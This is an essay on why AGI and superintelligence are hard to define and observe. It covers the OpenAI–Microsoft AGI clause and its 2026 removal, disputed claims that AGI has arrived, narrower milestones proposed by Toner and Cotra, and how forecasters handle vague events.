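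Forecasters can make a question clear by leaving out most of what people wanted to know. According to AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the forecasting website Metaculus has a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exam questions in maths, physics and computer science. Examiners can mark the answers, but an AI could pass and still be unable to do other things people do, such as run a shop.

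### An exact margin

AI Futures tries to define superintelligence in a way that is both exact and broad. Its definition requires an AI to lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

This works well for chess. If the median professional has a rating of 2,500 and the world champion 2,800, a superintelligence needs 3,400, and a tournament against other programs could show whether it has reached that. It works less well for proofreading. Suppose the median proofreader takes 60 minutes to check a chapter and the best takes 30. A superintelligence would then have to be 60 minutes faster than the best, which is impossible because the best takes only 30. If we measure chapters per hour instead, the median proofreader does one and the best does two, so a superintelligence has to do four. That allows 15 minutes per chapter, which is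 plenty of time for a computer.

The definition is therefore exact only after somebody has chosen a unit for each task. Nobody has a unit for commercial judgement or comforting a friend in which "twice as much" makes sense. "Virtually all" also leaves open, again, which tasks to exclude. We could observe this sort of superintelligence one task at a time where people already measure performance, but for the other tasks we would have to rely on trust or somebody's judgement. A system so far ahead that the choice of unit made no difference would be easier to recognise than one near the threshold.

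### The AGI clause

For several years, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in the company in 2019. Under an "AGI clause" in their contract, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI created AGI. According to the Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), the clause used essentially the same definition of AGI as OpenAI's charter.

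"Most economically valuable work" can be counted in many ways. In this case, billions depended on the count, and the two companies would have wanted to count differently. According to the blog monkfrom.earth, the 2019 version let OpenAI's board decide when to declare AGI, so the company that stood to gain from AGI would also have declared it.

The same blog dates a financial definition to December 2024. Press reports put the threshold at $100 billion in profit, although the companies haven't published the contract. Accountants can check a profit, so this test would have been far easier to apply than the charter's. But profit is only loosely related to what the charter describes. A company could earn $100 billion from advertisements beside a mediocre chatbot, or build a machine that outperforms everybody and earn very little because competitors had built one too.

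In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement with OpenAI. According to Lockwood's notes on the terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until a panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The panel made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI by itself, but it didn't clarify the definition, so its members would have had to decide for themselves what "most economically valuable work" meant. As late as February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement (quoted in Willison, 2026) that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged.

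Two months later, they dropped both when OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement on 27 April, which they said would provide "long-term clarity". OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison reads those words as the end of the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone, and that Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the independent panel is gone and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

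A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the press that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause. This is good evidence for the critics, because two companies with excellent lawyers and a strong reason to make the definition work ended up using calendar dates instead.

It isn't conclusive evidence, though. The Decoder cites a report that the immediate reason for renegotiating was OpenAI's wish to sell its products through Amazon, so Microsoft may have got rid of the clause as part of a trade. Vague terms are also common in law. Courts decide every day whether a driver took "reasonable care", but they can look at thousands of earlier cases, and nobody has ever ruled on a case of AGI.

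### Has it already happened?

While the companies were negotiating, other people announced that AGI existed. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, links to claims that serious people made in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026. Others still said it was a decade or more away.

In April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said of OpenAI's model o3 that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it. The policy writer Dean Ball later claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that GPT-6 Astra might mark the beginning of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

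Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, rejected Ball's claim because Opus 4.5 still couldn't do several useful things that people do, such as run a vending machine at a profit. Ball and Cotra were applying the same definition to the same model. They could agree about the vending machine and still disagree about whether the model met the definition, since a definition that requires "most" work allows some failures. Cotra added that if somebody wants to say we already have AGI, arguing about it isn't very interesting.

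A stated definition doesn't produce agreement either. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results of an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible.

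People who agree about what a system can do can also reach opposite verdicts on it if they use different definitions. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine a much better version of o3 with the same basic design. It always finds the right web page and can download and run any program it needs. When asked to play chess, it downloads a chess engine and beats everyone. But it can't keep a skill it learns on the job unless its developers retrain it.

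| Definition | Does the imagined system qualify? |
|---|---|
| Outperforms people at a wide variety of tasks | Plausibly yes |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Nobody can tell until employers have tried it |
| Matches a well-educated adult in ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No, because it stores nothing from experience |
| Learns new skills efficiently (Chollet) | Probably not |

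Aguilera Briones offers a method for handling such cases. He grades each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test
- whether the definition requires breadth
- whether it says if the system must act on its own
- whether it specifies who or what the system has to match
- whether the rule stays the same over time.

He doesn't add up the grades, because a total would hide the disagreements. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues gets three highs and two partials. OpenAI's charter gets a partial on everything. A definition that lets the claimant choose the tasks on which AI must outperform people gets four lows, and this kind of definition most easily supports a claim that AGI has arrived.

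Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check it or appeal, and who can change the rules. These are good questions to ask about the AGI clause. OpenAI wrote the definition and stood to gain from a verdict that AGI had been achieved, and at first its own board would have given that verdict. The 2025 agreement changed who would give the verdict but kept the definition.

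He acknowledges that the method has limits. He chose the definitions and assigned the grades himself, and nobody has yet tested whether other people would assign the same grades. The method also doesn't determine which definition Ball and Cotra should use, though using it would require them to write down which jobs they are counting before they argue about the vending machine.

### Is AGI a milestone at all?

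Kapoor and Narayanan think it matters very little who wins such arguments. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt an explosion and the bomb changed the world at once. They argue that AGI will have neither feature.

One argument that we won't be able to observe AGI is based on what its definitions refer to. Some refer to effects on the world, as OpenAI's charter does. Developers can't measure these effects in a laboratory. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people, which we shouldn't. Other definitions refer to what happens inside the system, such as whether it really understands cause and effect. Researchers can't easily see this, and machines keep passing the tests that were supposed to reveal it. Most definitions refer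 to behaviour on benchmarks, and developers can raise a benchmark score without making anything useful.

They add that the human work AI is measured against keeps changing. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to other work. If AI did all the world's bookkeeping for almost nothing, bookkeeping would make up hardly any of the economically valuable work, so mastering it would count for little under the charter. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids part of this problem by comparing AI with how well professionals performed in 2025.

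Kapoor and Narayanan expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, as those of electricity and computers did, because firms have to develop products, train staff and reorganise. An AI's effects on the world depend on how much power people give it as well as on its capabilities. They conclude that if a company declared AGI tomorrow, businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans.

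Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AGI can't be observed is convincing for systems near the threshold. Their argument against its importance relies on a prediction about how fast people will adopt AI, which could be wrong. An event can also matter even if nobody can identify it when it happens. The committee of economists that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007, and many people had lost their jobs by then. Kapoor and Narayanan do accept that AI systems that improve themselves could cause sudden changes. They want early warning of this, but they say that definitions of AGI don't capture it.

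Toner wants to drop the term "AGI" for a different reason. She thinks it was once useful but no longer refers to anything specific. When researchers adopted it in the early 2000s, AI programs recognised postcodes or filtered spam, and "AGI" referred to something much more capable. She compares the concept to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away. If AI had improved evenly, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time, but its abilities are so uneven that it has met some people's definitions while falling far short of others'.

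Toner suggests "superintelligence" as a word for AI far beyond today's. She admits that this term is vague too, but thinks such AI is still far enough away for the word to indicate a direction. It may not be far away for long. In the Cybernews poll, 5.9% of researchers said that AI considerably better than the best human experts in a wide range of fields already exists.

### Narrower milestones

Toner mainly advises naming the specific event we think will change things. She gives four examples: fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration. These differ from one another, but they aren't all easier to observe than AGI, since philosophers have argued about consciousness for much longer than anyone has argued about AGI.

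Cotra's milestone is a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems and robots that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain the power stations, and eventually mine quartz, make chips and build new data centres. She thinks this might be possible within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

This has several advantages over "better than humans at everything". Nobody has to weigh memory against social skills, because the systems either keep going or stop. It is also directly connected to one of the dangers Cotra studies, since an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would soon shut down too. And it makes disagreements obvious. She suspects that many people who say we already have AGI would find her forecast absurd.

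We can't run the test, however, and wouldn't want to. Cotra expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work, people still do a few jobs, and nobody is sure whether AI could replace them. The milestone also depends on what people choose to build. If they keep running the power stations themselves, there might be no self-sufficient AI population even though AI could do the job. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage, because she expects companies to automate their own production as soon as they can.

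A self-sufficient population wouldn't necessarily be better than us at everything. Bacteria have been copying themselves without our help for billions of years. Cotra's systems would need to be far more capable than bacteria and to invent new technology, but they could do all of that and still be worse than humans at some things, such as telling jokes. The milestone therefore replaces the target of exceeding humans at everything with a different one, which may matter more.

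Automated AI research is closer, and people can already measure parts of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, so AI may automate it before most other work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic estimates that more than 90% of its AI research work is at or above the level where "AI collaborates", two levels below full autonomy. In November 2026, AI agents at OpenAI did 5.7 workdays of effort for each workday of human labour.

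These numbers show that adoption can be quick at AI companies, but not how near full automation is. The companies report the figures themselves, and even if agents do a large amount of work, people may still do the part that matters most. If a novelist has six assistants who check facts all day, they do six workdays for each of hers, but the book won't get written without her. The paper claims only that companies are close to handing over the execution of the work.

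Researchers who agree on a narrower event can still disagree about when it will happen. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, who broadly agreed that AI would get better at programming and mathematics and gradually turn from an assistant into a developer of AI. They disagreed about how soon this would happen, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

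### Forecasting a vague event

Forecasters may be able to keep the broad event as their target. Economists, for example, regularly forecast recessions even though the committee that dates them has no exact formula. This works because the committee's judgement is usually close to what other economists would say.

We can calculate how much vagueness harms a forecast. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that by 2040 there will be an AI that every reasonable judge would call better than humans at everything, a 10% chance of one that judges would argue about, and a 50% chance that no AI will come close. However the judges settle the disputed case, the forecast that AI will exceed humans at everything by 2040 stays between 40% and 50%. The vagueness adds at most 10 percentage points of uncertainty, which is probably less than the forecaster's uncertainty about how fast AI will improve.

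The same applies to dates. A forecaster can tolerate an argument of several years about exactly when AGI arrived, but a company that loses its licence on that date can't. People have been claiming since at least April 2025 that AGI exists, and about a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll agreed in October 2026, so the argument has already lasted 18 months. It might last another ten years, but that is still shorter than the range of forecast dates. Assuming that AGI comes this century, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 25% chance of it by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, which is 26 years later.

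A vague event can be worth forecasting, even if it would make a poor contract term, as long as judges will mostly agree in the end on whether it has happened. The institute builds this condition into its question by asking whether a majority of its own panel will say that AGI exists.

Forecasts of what other people will say are easy to misread. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts which of several scenarios panelists would choose as the best match for the state of AI in 2030. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the scenario with rapid progress. The institute reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected.

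The correction matters because two people can expect the same average share of the panel to choose the rapid scenario but disagree about the chance that a majority will. Leila is sure that exactly 23% of the panel will choose it, so she gives a majority no chance. Omar thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will, so he gives a majority a 23% chance. Both expect 23% of the panel on average. The newer question about AGI avoids this problem by asking directly for the probability of a majority.

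Having a panel of judges decide whether AGI has been achieved doesn't guarantee that standards will stay the same. People changed theirs when computers mastered chess. A panel in 2050 may include experts who have worked with excellent AI systems since childhood and notice mainly what those systems get wrong. They might refuse to call a system AGI even if it would have convinced every member of a panel in 2026.
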